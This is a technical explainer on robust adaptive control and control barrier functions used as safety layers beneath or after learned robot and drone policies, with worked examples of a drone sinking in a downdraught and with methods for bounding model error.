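# Robust Adaptive Control as a Safety Layer for Learned Controllers

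## Learned controllers, model error and two kinds of safety layer

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, usually many times a second. Engineers traditionally derive the rule by hand from equations of motion. A learned policy is a controller produced by training, usually a neural network. It is trained either to imitate recordings of an expert (imitation learning) or to maximize a reward through trial and error, mostly in a simulator (reinforcement learning). Training does not prove how the policy will behave on a machine that differs from the one in the training data.

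Robust adaptive control is a branch of control engineering, with roots in the 1950s, for machines whose equations the designer only partly knows. It provides methods for estimating a model's error while the machine runs and for proving a limit on the harm that error can cause. Engineers have begun to add these methods to learned policies as a safety layer, without changing the policies themselves.

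### How a learned policy fails

One way a learned controller can fail is by copying an expert imperfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study a learner that has an expert's recorded trajectories and no further access to the expert or the machine. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit the recorded commands to the recorded states. Because the fit is never perfect, the policy sometimes gives a slightly wrong command. This moves the machine slightly off the expert's path, where the policy had less training data and makes slightly larger errors, so the errors compound.

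Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the machine is exponentially stable (a disturbance dies away exponentially fast) and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two possible machines that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own machine and would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates well on the data must destabilise one of the two. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the machine's dynamics. The result is also a worst case, and it can be avoided with policies that output several commands at a time, diffusion policies (which generate commands by a learned random process), or demonstrations that cover a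 wide enough spread of states.

Copying the expert more closely does not prevent failures caused by differences between the machine and its model. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual talk of an "imitation gap", the distance between the learner's trajectory and the expert's, because a wrong model, an outside disturbance or an uncertain starting state will push the machine off course even if the policy reproduces the expert exactly.

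*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to hover a drone in a simulator that treated the drone as little more than a point mass, then tested it in a more realistic simulator, with and without a constant push along all three axes. With no push, the drone settled 0.128 m from its target. A push of 0.5 m/s² per axis raised the error to 0.328 m, and 2 m/s² raised it to 1.228 m.

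The common remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator so that the policy is trained under many conditions. Pan and colleagues also tested such a policy, trained with random pushes of up to 1 m/s² per axis and given a running estimate of the push in flight. Under the small push it hovered within a centimetre. Under the large push, which was outside its training range, its hovering error was 0.231 m, and it crashed on both of the moving trajectories in the test. The estimate was of limited use there because the policy had not been trained on estimates that large.

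### Kinds of model error

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the commands to come, fixes its future motion. The input u is the command. The nominal model is the designer's equation of motion, which for the methods here generally has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is the motion with zero input and g describes how the input acts. For a quadrotor, the four-rotor drone that most experiments use, the state comprises position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The input consists of one total thrust, which always points along the drone's own vertical axis, and three turning moments.

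Model error is whatever must be added to the right-hand side of the equation to make it true. Engineers classify it by where it acts. Matched uncertainty enters through the same channels as the input, so the input can cancel it directly. *L1Quad* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a wrong mass. If the designer assumes mass m and the true mass is M, a commanded thrust F has the same effect as thrust F + F(m − M)/M on the assumed drone. Pan and colleagues bolted a stand to a 190 g drone, which raised its mass to 260 g. By this formula, the heavier drone behaves like the original with 27 per cent of its thrust missing. The controller can correct this by commanding more thrust, because thrust is an input. A sagging battery and a chipped propeller also cause matched errors.

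A side wind, by contrast, pushes across the thrust axis, where a quadrotor can't produce force until it tilts. Wu and colleagues call it the most common unmatched uncertainty for quadrotors, meaning an error that no command can cancel at the moment it acts.

Model errors also differ in how much the designer knows about their form. Parametric uncertainty has a known formula in which some numbers, the parameters, are unknown. The wrong mass is parametric as well as matched. Non-parametric uncertainty lacks a known formula, and the designer may know only how large the force can be and how fast it can change, as with the disturbed air close to the ground. A limit on the error's size, rate of change or parameters is called an uncertainty bound.

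Unmodelled dynamics are extra states that the nominal model leaves out. For example, a motor takes time to reach a commanded thrust. The drones of Pan and colleagues had motor time constants (the time needed to cover about two thirds of a step change) of 25 and 33 milliseconds. The model of Wu and colleagues and many simulators omit motor dynamics. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, reports "catastrophic oscillations" when policies trained without this delay run on real hardware. Unlike an unknown force, which a controller can estimate and subtract, this kind of error is awkward to correct because it changes how the machine responds to the correction.

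### Robust control, adaptive control and their combination

Robust control handles model error with a fixed controller, which the engineer designs to work acceptably for every machine within an uncertainty bound around a nominal model. Adaptive control estimates the unknown quantities from measurements during operation and adjusts the controller accordingly.

In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) compare robust and adaptive control on a simulated machine whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 rad/s during the run. The designer's model also omits a fast component. An ordinary fixed controller, tuned for the original frequency, performs badly after the drop. A robust fixed controller is slightly slower from the start but still performs acceptably afterwards. An adaptive controller goes through a rough transient and then recovers its original performance, except for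 a residual high-frequency oscillation that arises because the estimator is fitting a model without the fast component. Filtering removes the oscillation but slows adaptation slightly. Adding adaptation to the robust controller avoids the oscillation without filtering and gives a smaller transient.

That leftover oscillation is the reason for the phrase "robust adaptive". An adaptive law derived only for unknown parameters can perform badly when the model has other errors. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) states that a controller must adapt to parametric error and also be robust to unmodelled dynamics. Adding this robustness usually restricts the resulting guarantees to a limited region of states.

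The transient matters more for safety than for performance. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, observe that classical adaptive guarantees cover the state and the estimation error jointly, so the state may grow large before it settles. A machine that must never touch a wall could hit it in that time. Taylor and Ames obtain a stricter guarantee by assuming more about the initial estimation error. This is typical, because a layer that must be safe from the first instant needs a bound on how wrong its estimates are at that instant.

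### Two places to put the layer

One kind of safety layer sits between the policy and the motors. The policy maps the state x to a command π(x). An adaptive compensator uses the difference between the machine's measured motion and the nominal model's prediction as an estimate of the model error, and adds a command a to cancel it. The motors receive π(x) + a. If the cancellation works, the machine responds to the policy's commands like the model on which the policy was trained. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add a compensator of this type (the L1 design) to an ordinary reinforcement-learned policy. They offer it as an alternative to training one fixed policy for all expected conditions, which tends to make the policy cautious in all of them because it must handle the worst case.

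The compensator guarantees that the real state stays within a tube, a region of known radius around the planned trajectory. Wu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a quadrotor that uses a hand-designed controller instead of a learned policy. The tube limits the state's distance from the plan but does not ensure that the plan avoids obstacles.

The other kind of layer, a safety filter, sits after the policy and can overrule it. The filter uses the measured state to check the proposed command against a constraint, then passes the command on or replaces it. It does not change commands when the system is away from danger. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, describes this arrangement as a policy that proposes and an independent mechanism that authorises. The two kinds of layer can also run together. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded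 Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) filters the command to an idealised reference model and uses an adaptive controller to make the real machine follow that model.

### The barrier condition

The designer of a safety filter picks a function h of the state and calls the states with h(x) ≥ 0 the safe set. In this literature, a system is safe if this set is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it.

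The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a set of this form is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at its boundary. For a controller this test comes late, since it asks for nothing until the state has reached the edge. Requiring that h never decrease anywhere would be safe and nearly useless, because the machine could never move closer to the boundary than it already was. The modern condition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out, lies in between. It lets h fall, but more slowly the closer h is to zero:

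∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h under command u. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a positive constant times h, which lets h shrink no faster than a decaying exponential, so a positive h never reaches zero. If every state has a permitted command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

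The filter then picks, among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the one nearest to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u, subject to the barrier condition.

This is a quadratic program, since it minimises a squared distance subject to constraints that are linear in u. With a single constraint and no input limits, it has an explicit solution, which leaves the command unchanged if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise makes the smallest correction that meets the constraint with equality.

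Ames and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant under any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets the condition, provided that h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary. The result also requires the input to appear in the first derivative of h. It does not when h is a drone's height and u is its thrust, because thrust sets acceleration. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) handles such cases with a chain of barrier functions, one for each derivative. Finally, the result requires f and g to be correct.

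### A drone above a floor

A one-line machine is enough to show what happens when they are not. A drone hovers at height x metres above a floor and accepts a commanded climb rate u in metres per second. The air is sinking at an unknown constant rate θ, somewhere between 0 and 1 m/s. The motion is

dx/dt = u − θ,

the constraint is x ≥ 0, and so h(x) = x. The example adapts one that Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, use to expose a fault in an earlier adaptive filter. The error here is matched and parametric, the easiest kind there is.

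Suppose the policy learned to hold the drone's height in still air, where the right command is u = 0. In a downdraught of 0.6 m/s, that command lets the drone sink at 0.6 m/s, and from half a metre up it goes through the floor after 0.83 seconds. A policy that corrects the drone's height does better but can still be unsafe. With u = k(r − x), where r is the target height and k a gain, the drone settles θ/k below the target, which is below the floor whenever θ/k exceeds r.

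A barrier filter built on the nominal model does not keep the drone above the floor. The model omits θ, so with α(h) = αx the barrier condition is u ≥ −αx. The command u = 0 satisfies this at every height above the floor, so the filter passes it unchanged and the drone sinks as before. The filter starts to push upwards only once the drone is below the floor, and it brings the drone to rest at a depth of θ/α.

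The robust repair is to demand that the condition hold for the worst disturbance within the bound. In the general form that *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) gives, the designer adds to the required rate of change of h the most that the disturbance could subtract from it. Here that is 1 m/s, and the fixed worst-case filter becomes

u ≥ 1 − αx.

Since θ is at most 1, dx/dt = u − θ ≥ 1 − αx − 1 = −αx. So x decays no faster than exponentially and never crosses zero.

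The filter intervenes unnecessarily in still air. With α = 1 per second, it commands a climb at any height below one metre, whether or not the air is moving. A drone told to hover at half a metre therefore rises to one metre and stays there. The table compares the rules for a drone starting at 0.5 m, with a policy command of zero and α = 1 per second. The last row shows an ideal filter that receives the true θ.

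| Rule | Still air (θ = 0) | θ = 0.6 m/s | θ = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, u = 0 | stays at 0.5 m | hits the floor at 0.83 s | hits the floor at 0.5 s |
| Nominal filter, u ≥ −x | stays at 0.5 m | hits the floor at 0.83 s | hits the floor at 0.5 s |
| Fixed worst-case filter, u ≥ 1 − x | climbs to 1 m | sinks to 0.4 m | sinks towards 0, never reaches it |
| Filter with true θ, u ≥ θ − x | stays at 0.5 m | sinks towards 0, never reaches it | sinks towards 0, never reaches it |

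The ideal filter doesn't change the policy's commands in still air, which is the benefit adaptation is meant to provide. But in a 0.6 m/s downdraught, it lets the drone sink closer to the floor than the worst-case filter does. Forward invariance only requires that the drone not cross the boundary, so a filter that interferes as little as possible will let it go right up to that boundary. A compensator would hold the drone at half a metre by adding a command close to θ to cancel the downdraught.

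A larger α reduces the needless climb because the filter intervenes only below a height of 1/α, which is 20 cm at α = 5. The correction then has to build up over a much shorter distance above the floor. This is harmless in this model, where the climb rate changes instantly, but risky on a drone with slow motors.

A more cautious bound has the opposite effect. If the designer allows for downdraughts of 2 m/s, the filter at α = 1 holds the drone two metres above the floor in still air. Fisher and colleagues complain more generally that robust methods can be very conservative, depending on the size of the uncertainty. A bound that is too small is worse. In a downdraught of 1.2 m/s, the filter designed for 1 m/s lets the drone sink through the floor and settle 20 cm below it.

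## Setting the bounds on model error

The filter that kept the drone above its floor relied on a bound of 1 m/s on the downdraught. Every guarantee of this kind assumes such a bound, which the designer has to find from physics, recorded data or a learned model of the error. The form of the bound matters as well as its size, because the form determines what a proof can conclude and what evidence the designer needs.

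### Four forms of bound

The most specific form of bound is a known set that contains a list of constant parameters. Lopez and colleagues write the model error as known functions of the state, called regressors, multiplied by unknown constants θ that lie in a known convex set. In the drone example, the regressor is 1 and the set is the interval from 0 to 1 m/s. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller example, a simulated car following another. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so the squared speed is a regressor. Its unknown coefficient lies between 0.1 and 0.6 kg/m, and the unknown speed of the car in front lies between 20 and 32 m/s. Engineers can often take such ranges from physics, and a little data narrows them because so few numbers are unknown. This form supports the strongest conclusion, that the state never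 leaves the safe set, but it fails if the regressors cannot express part of the real error.

The effect of setting too wide a range depends on the design. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), the range only limits the estimator and does not enter the control law, so an overestimate is harmless. The safety-buffer method of Fisher and colleagues needs a safe set that is large compared with a ball whose diameter grows with the initial uncertainty, so if the safe set is small, too wide a range can mean that the theorem no longer applies.

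The second form does without a formula. Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020), in *Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, treat the error as an unknown function d(t, x) of time and state, with three known limits:

‖d‖ ≤ Δ, ‖∂d/∂x‖ ≤ Δₓ, ‖∂d/∂t‖ ≤ Δₜ.

The derivatives need limits because every estimate is slightly out of date, and without a limit the true value could have changed by any amount since the estimate was made. If the downdraught changes by at most 0.5 m/s each second and the estimate is a tenth of a second old, the delay adds at most 0.05 m/s of error.

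Lakshmanan and colleagues use these limits to compute the radius of a tube around the planned trajectory. In one simulation, with a disturbance of 0.1 sin 2t, their formulas give a radius of about 0.041, while the actual deviation from the trajectory stayed below 0.02. Recorded model errors plus a margin can justify the limit on the error's size. The limits on its derivatives are harder to justify, because a sampled record does not show what happened between samples and differentiating it amplifies the noise.

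Some disturbances have no maximum size at all. The usual model of random buffeting is Brownian motion, which will sooner or later exceed any fixed limit. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, therefore use a third form, growth bounds. They split the motion into drift, the average push, and diffusion, the strength of the noise, and allow unknown errors in both. Instead of capping these errors, they limit how fast the errors grow with the state. A typical growth bound, which they place on the known part of the drift, is

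‖f(t, x)‖² ≤ Δ²(1 + ‖x‖²).

It lets the push grow without limit, but at large distances no faster than in proportion to the distance. The conclusion is therefore weaker, since it describes the probability distribution of the state and individual runs may stray further.

The fourth form is a set of probability distributions, usually all those within a stated Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. This distance measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses this form for a planner that must keep the probability of breaking a constraint below some level. The planner can compute probabilities only for the nominal model. If the distance between the nominal and true distributions is known, the planner can keep the probability below that level for every distribution within that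 distance of the nominal one.

Suppose the distance for the drone's height is 5 cm, in the version that averages squared gaps. One can then pair nominal heights with real ones so that the root-mean-square gap is at most 5 cm. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds 50 cm with probability at most (5/50)², or 1 per cent. If the nominal drone always stays at least 50 cm above the floor, the real one has at most a 1 per cent chance of being below the floor at any moment. The chance that it drops below the floor at some point in a long flight can be higher.

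Earlier methods assumed this distance or estimated it from samples of the true disturbance. L1-DRAC needs no samples because its compensator lets the designer compute the distance before the run. The planner in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) also gets its distance from L1-DRAC, and the design constants in that paper depend on growth and continuity bounds. The fourth form can therefore be computed from the third, but the designer still has to justify the growth bounds.

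| Form of bound | What one can prove from it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant parameters in a known set, with known regressors | The state never leaves the safe set | Physical ranges for a few numbers, which measurements then narrow |
| Function with limits on its size and derivatives | The state stays in a tube of computable radius | Recorded errors for the size, mostly physics for the rates of change |
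| Growth bounds on drift and noise | The distribution of states stays within a computable distance of the nominal one | Physical arguments about how errors scale, since data seldom reach distant states |
| Set of distributions | The probability of breaking a constraint stays below a chosen level | Many independent samples, or a calculation from growth bounds |

### Narrowing a parameter range during operation

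Set-membership identification narrows the first kind of bound while the machine runs. It keeps every value of θ that is still consistent with the measurements, whereas most estimators look for the single best value. Lopez and colleagues combine it with an adaptive barrier filter and test the combination on a simulated aircraft's pitch motion. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) uses set-membership identification to make a robot's filter less conservative.

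The method starts from the initial range for θ, which for the drone is 0 to 1 m/s. At each measurement, it finds the values of θ that would explain the observed motion and keeps those that are also in the current range. The model is dx/dt = u − θ, so θ equals the command minus the climb rate. If the command is zero and the instrument shows a climb rate of −0.4 m/s, accurate to within 0.1 m/s, then θ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s. This interval is inside the initial range, so it becomes the new range. A second reading of −0.45 m/s allows 0.35 to 0.55 m/s, which narrows the range to 0.35 to 0.5 m/s.

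The filter now has to guard against a downdraught of 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, so its condition relaxes from u ≥ 1 − x to u ≥ 0.5 − x. If the true downdraught is 0.4 m/s and the policy commands zero, the drone settles at 10 cm instead of 60 cm. In still air, the readings would have moved the range towards zero and removed most of the needless climb.

When a model has several uncertain parameters, each measurement rules out some combinations of their values. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) uses a pair of linear programs to find the smallest and largest remaining value of each parameter, and keeps the box that these values define. This simplification is safe because the box contains every remaining combination, though it may also include some that the measurements ruled out.

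Cohen and colleagues' version also doesn't need the rate of change of the whole state, which few machines measure and which is noisy when computed from position readings. Instead, it integrates the model over a short window and compares the predicted change in state with the measured one. Over one second with zero command, a downdraught of 0.4 m/s lowers the drone by 40 cm. If the measured drop is uncertain by 2 cm either way, θ lies between 0.38 and 0.42 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, the same 2 cm makes θ uncertain by 0.2 m/s either way. A longer window therefore bounds θ more tightly, provided that θ stays constant throughout it.

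Cohen and colleagues prove that the true parameters always stay in the set. Their proof uses a model with no disturbance, so any positive error allowance is enough. On a real machine, the allowance must cover noise, disturbances, numerical error and any dynamics the model omits. An engineer who lowers the allowance just to make the set shrink faster loses the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that safety requires only that the set contain the true parameter values, so it need not shrink to a point. Finding the exact values usually takes persistent excitation, meaning commands varied enough to separate the effects of the parameters. Suppose the drone's motors also had an unknown strength b, so that dx/dt = bu − θ. Hovering at a constant command u would reveal only the combination bu − θ, however long the drone hovered. The filter could still protect against every remaining pair of b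 and θ, but it would have to be somewhat more cautious.

Lopez and colleagues tighten the safe set by a margin that depends on the largest possible parameter error, and state that the tightened set stays invariant as that error falls. Liu and colleagues argue that the proof holds in discrete time but not in continuous time. Their objection concerns only the tightened set, and the original safe set remains protected.

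### A parameter that drifts

All of this assumes that θ is constant. Suppose the range is 0.3 to 0.5 m/s, and the downdraught then strengthens to 0.55 m/s. The instrument measures the new value exactly, but the algorithm still allows for an error of 0.1 m/s, so the reading is consistent with 0.45 to 0.65 m/s. The overlap with the old range, 0.45 to 0.5 m/s, is not empty, but it excludes the true value.

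The set has narrowed, which an operator would normally take to mean better knowledge. Further exact readings of 0.55 m/s leave the interval unchanged. The filter guards against 0.5 m/s, so with α = 1 and a policy command of zero, a drone starting half a metre above the floor drops below it after 2.4 seconds and settles 5 cm beneath it.

An empty set would at least show that something was wrong, but the set becomes empty only when a reading exceeds 0.6 m/s. Since a reading can be 0.1 m/s too low, the true downdraught could reach 0.7 m/s without emptying the set. More data can make the problem worse by shrinking the set, because a smaller change in the parameter can then put its true value outside.

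Calling a parameter constant therefore means bounding its rate of change at zero. That is reasonable for the mass of a drone with a fixed load, but not for wind or battery voltage. A designer who can bound the drift can fix the algorithm by widening the old range before taking its overlap with each new reading. If θ can change by up to 0.15 m/s between readings, 0.3 to 0.5 becomes 0.15 to 0.65, and the overlap with the new reading is 0.45 to 0.65, which contains the true value. But the set may now grow between readings, and the safety theorem of Lopez and colleagues for a changing set requires that the largest possible error never increase.

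The alternative is to model the parameter as constant and treat its drift as an extra bounded disturbance, as *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* suggests for slow changes. Liu and colleagues do this in their car simulation, where the car in front has a constant nominal speed plus a bounded variation. The theorem still applies, but the filter must always keep the additional margin.

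### Bounds learned with Gaussian processes

A designer with no formula for the error can estimate the error from data, usually with Gaussian-process regression. The designer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the errors at two states are correlated, based on how smooth they expect the error to be. The regression then uses recorded errors to compute a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the error at every state x. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the estimate is, and it is small near the data and grows away from them.

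In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) bound each component of the disturbance on a fleet of wheeled robots by the interval μ(x) ± kσ(x), where μ and σ are the component's estimated mean and standard deviation. The filter guards against the worst value in this interval. The robots gather data efficiently by driving to the states where σ is largest. The method assumes that the disturbance does not change over time.

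With k = 2, a Gaussian quantity falls inside its interval 95.5 per cent of the time, but that figure applies to one component at one state. The robots' model has three uncertain components, and if their errors were independent, all three would lie inside together only 87 per cent of the time. The barrier proof requires the disturbance to lie inside its set at every state the robot visits, so 95.5 per cent is not the probability of a safe run. Emam and colleagues also describe a simpler option, a box around more than 99 per cent of the recorded errors, and the same caution applies. Their filter has to produce over 100 commands a second, so if one error in a hundred fell outside the box, there would be about one breach per second.

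Gahlawat, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *L1-GP*, use a bound that covers a whole region X at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error f satisfies

‖f(x) − μ(x)‖ ≤ √β ‖σ(x)‖ + γ for all x in X,

where the norms take the largest component. The reasoning behind it begins by laying a fine grid of points over the region. A Gaussian tail bound applies to each component at each grid point, and β is large enough for all of them to hold together:

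β = 2 log(mM/δ),

where m is the number of components and M the number of grid points. The term γ covers the gaps between grid points, using limits on how fast the functions can change.

Covering the whole region widens the bound considerably. In their multirotor simulation, the region was a cube with sides of 30 units in a three-dimensional state space, the grid spacing was 0.001 and δ was 0.01, which put M above a trillion and √β between eight and nine. The bound therefore extends more than eight standard deviations on each side, whereas Emam and colleagues suggest two.

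The theorem also assumes that the true error is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the designer knows, that the measurement noise is Gaussian, and that the error's derivative has a known limit. The probability 1 − δ therefore refers to a population of hypothetical machines whose errors follow the chosen kernel, not to the fraction of flights on which one particular machine will respect the bound. If the kernel is wrong, the probability may have little to do with that machine. The simulation by Gahlawat and colleagues illustrates the controller well enough but does not test the bound, because they set the kernel's two main settings to 1 without fitting them and left out γ, arguing that a finer grid can make it arbitrarily small.

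A bad error bound affects L1-GP less than it affects a barrier filter, because L1-GP uses the bound only to decide how quickly to rely on the learned model. The learned correction passes through a low-pass filter whose bandwidth rises from almost zero to its full value as the computed error bound shrinks. A fast adaptive compensator cancels what the learned model misses, and takes over again if the error suddenly changes. The condition for choosing the compensator's filter depends on the assumed limits on the error and its derivative, not on the Gaussian process. Gahlawat and colleagues do not prove stability for the combined controller, but point to earlier work whose ideas would establish it. Emam and colleagues use the learned interval itself as the safety margin, so an interval that is too narrow directly weakens their filter.

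### Checking a learned bound against new data

Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, lets an engineer calibrate a learned bound without assuming that the kernel is correct. It uses test runs that were not used to fit the model. Suppose there are 99 test flights. For each one, the engineer records the largest ratio of actual error to predicted standard deviation σ, then sorts the 99 ratios and takes the 95th smallest as the multiplier k. The model error on the next flight will stay within kσ throughout with probability at least 95 per cent. This probability accounts for chance variation in all 100 flights, including the 99 used for calibration. The guarantee is more useful to an assessor than one about draws from a kernel because it refers to flights.

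Evidence for a bound on model error should be counted in flights rather than readings. Ten thousand readings from one afternoon share the same weather and battery, so they are much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent tests. It takes about 300 independent flights without a breach to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 flight in 100 breaks a fixed bound.

The test flights must also be flown under the same conditions as later operation. A new policy or a retuned safety filter takes the machine to different states, where the errors may differ, so calibration data from the old controller no longer support the bound.

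### Bounds that hold only near the plan

This dependence on where the machine goes appears to create a circular requirement. A bound may hold only in the region where engineers have measured the error, but the safety layer needs the bound to keep the machine in that region.

Suppose engineers have measured the downdraught between heights of 1.5 and 2.5 m and found it to lie between 0 and 1 m/s, but know nothing about the air elsewhere. The drone starts at its target height of 2 m and uses the command u = 4(2 − x). As long as the downdraught is at most 1 m/s, the drone sinks less than 25 cm below the target. It therefore stays inside the measured region. To leave, it would have to sink 50 cm, to 1.5 m. Until it first reached that height, it would still be inside the region, where the bound holds, and would have sunk less than 25 cm, so it can never reach 1.5 m.

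With a gain of 1.5 instead of 4, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 67 cm on how far the drone can sink. That bound is too large to prove that the drone stays in the region, although it still might.

Lakshmanan and colleagues face the same circularity, since they assume their limits on d only inside the tube. One of their examples includes an error of 0.1‖x‖, which is bounded in a tube of finite size but not over all states. Their analysis uses a reference system, an idealised version of the machine in which the compensator receives the exact error and cancels as much of it as its filter allows. The reference system stays within ρᵣ of the plan. If the real state has been in the tube up to some time, its distance from the reference system has been strictly less than ρₐ throughout, including at that time. The tube's radius is ρᵣ + ρₐ, so the real state is still strictly inside, and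 there can be no first moment at which it leaves.

The designer has to choose a tube radius for which this works. A wider tube contains more states, so the limits on the error inside it may be larger, which would require a faster compensator. In the model of Lakshmanan and colleagues, a high enough filter bandwidth always satisfies the conditions, though they warn that a high bandwidth reduces robustness. The argument also requires the machine to start inside the tube and to move continuously. A collision that changes its velocity almost instantly can carry the state across the boundary without the gradual approach the proof relies on.

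Most importantly, the bound must hold everywhere in the tube, and the controller's behaviour may not show when it doesn't. The compensator from Lakshmanan and colleagues limits its error estimate to the assumed bound Δ. If Δ is 1 m/s and the real downdraught is 1.2 m/s, the estimate can rise only to 1 m/s, which is a normal value in this design. An estimate that stays at the bound for a long time should make an engineer suspicious, but detecting a violation reliably requires a separate online alarm.

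## Compensating for model error beneath the policy

A narrow tube lets a machine work close to obstacles, and a controller can keep the tube narrow by cancelling most of the model error as it arises. Lakshmanan and colleagues do this with an L1 adaptive compensator, a design that Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao set out in a 2010 book. The error has to be matched, so the equation of motion is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d(t, x)),

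with f and g known and d unknown. The command is a sum, u = b + a. The baseline command b comes from a controller that works well on the nominal model, and the compensator adds a to cancel d. Lakshmanan and colleagues use a hand-designed baseline, whereas for Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, b is the learned policy's command.

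### Predictor, adaptation law and filter

The state predictor is a copy of the nominal model that runs alongside the machine and receives the same commands:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d̂) + A(x̂ − x).

Here x̂ is the predicted state, d̂ is the current estimate of the error, and A is a matrix that the designer chooses so that old prediction errors die away. Subtracting the machine's own equation gives the behaviour of the prediction error e = x̂ − x:

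de/dt = Ae + g(x)(d̂ − d).

The command u has dropped out, because it enters both equations. A prediction error that refuses to die away therefore means that the estimate is wrong, whatever the policy happens to be doing. (This assumes that the motors carry out the same command that the predictor receives.)

The adaptation law uses the prediction error to correct the estimate:

rate of change of d̂ = Γ Proj(d̂, −g(x)ᵀPe).

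The number Γ is the adaptation rate. P is a fixed matrix computed from A, and Proj is a projection that keeps the estimate within the known bound. Finally, a low-pass filter turns the estimate into a command:

da/dt = −ω(a + d̂).

The adaptive command moves towards −d̂ at a speed set by the bandwidth ω. It follows slow changes in the estimate almost exactly and mostly filters out fast ones.

For the drone above the floor, dx/dt = u − θ, so f is zero, g is 1 and d is −θ. When a downdraught begins, the drone sinks below its predicted height and e becomes positive. The adaptation law then lowers d̂ from zero towards −θ, and the filter raises a towards θ, the extra climb rate needed to offset the downdraught.

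### Keeping the estimate within the bound

Without a limit, a faulty sensor could drive the estimate to any size. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, analyse the usual way of imposing one. The designer allows a thin layer of thickness s outside the bound Δ and defines

p(d̂) = (‖d̂‖² − Δ²) / ((Δ + s)² − Δ²),

which is 0 on the bound and 1 on the outer surface of the layer. While the estimate is within the bound, the adaptation law runs unchanged. In the layer, the projection removes a fraction p of the outward part of any correction y:

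Proj(d̂, y) = y − p(d̂) n(nᵀy), if p(d̂) > 0 and nᵀy > 0,

where n is the unit vector pointing straight out. Corrections that point inwards or along the surface pass untouched. With a bound of 1 m/s and a layer of 0.1 m/s, an estimate of 1.05 m/s loses about half of its outward speed, and an estimate of 1.1 m/s cannot grow at all.

Lavretsky and colleagues prove two facts that the tube theorem uses. An estimate that starts inside the outer surface stays inside it. And for any true error d within the inner bound,

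(d̂ − d)ᵀ(Proj(d̂, y) − y) ≤ 0,

so the projection never pushes the estimate away from the truth.

Whether this inequality holds depends on where the layer is placed. The formula in *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021), a paper on flight control, puts the layer inside the stated limit. With a limit of 1 m/s and a tolerance of 0.1, the layer begins at 0.95 m/s, and the inequality is guaranteed only for downdraughts weaker than that. A designer who uses this formula should set the limit a little above the bound.

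### Why the filter is there

If the estimate went straight to the motors, a very large Γ could send them rapid oscillations. Suppose a 0.5 m/s downdraught hits the drone, with A = −1, P = 1 and Γ = 10,000. The prediction error and the estimate then behave like a weight on a spring, with a frequency of √Γ, or 100 rad/s. The estimated downdraught overshoots to almost 1 m/s and swings around the correct value about sixteen times a second, taking several seconds to settle, even though the prediction error never exceeds 5 mm.

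So with this law, a tiny prediction error means only that the estimate is right on average over a short time. The filter does this averaging, and with ω = 10 rad/s it passes about a tenth of the swing, so the adaptive command wobbles by 0.05 m/s. Raising Γ to a million makes the swing ten times faster, which reduces the wobble to 0.005 m/s. Lakshmanan and colleagues prove that, in general, the prediction error and the filtered estimation error both have bounds proportional to 1/√Γ. The bound on the filtered error also grows with ω, because a faster filter averages over a shorter time.

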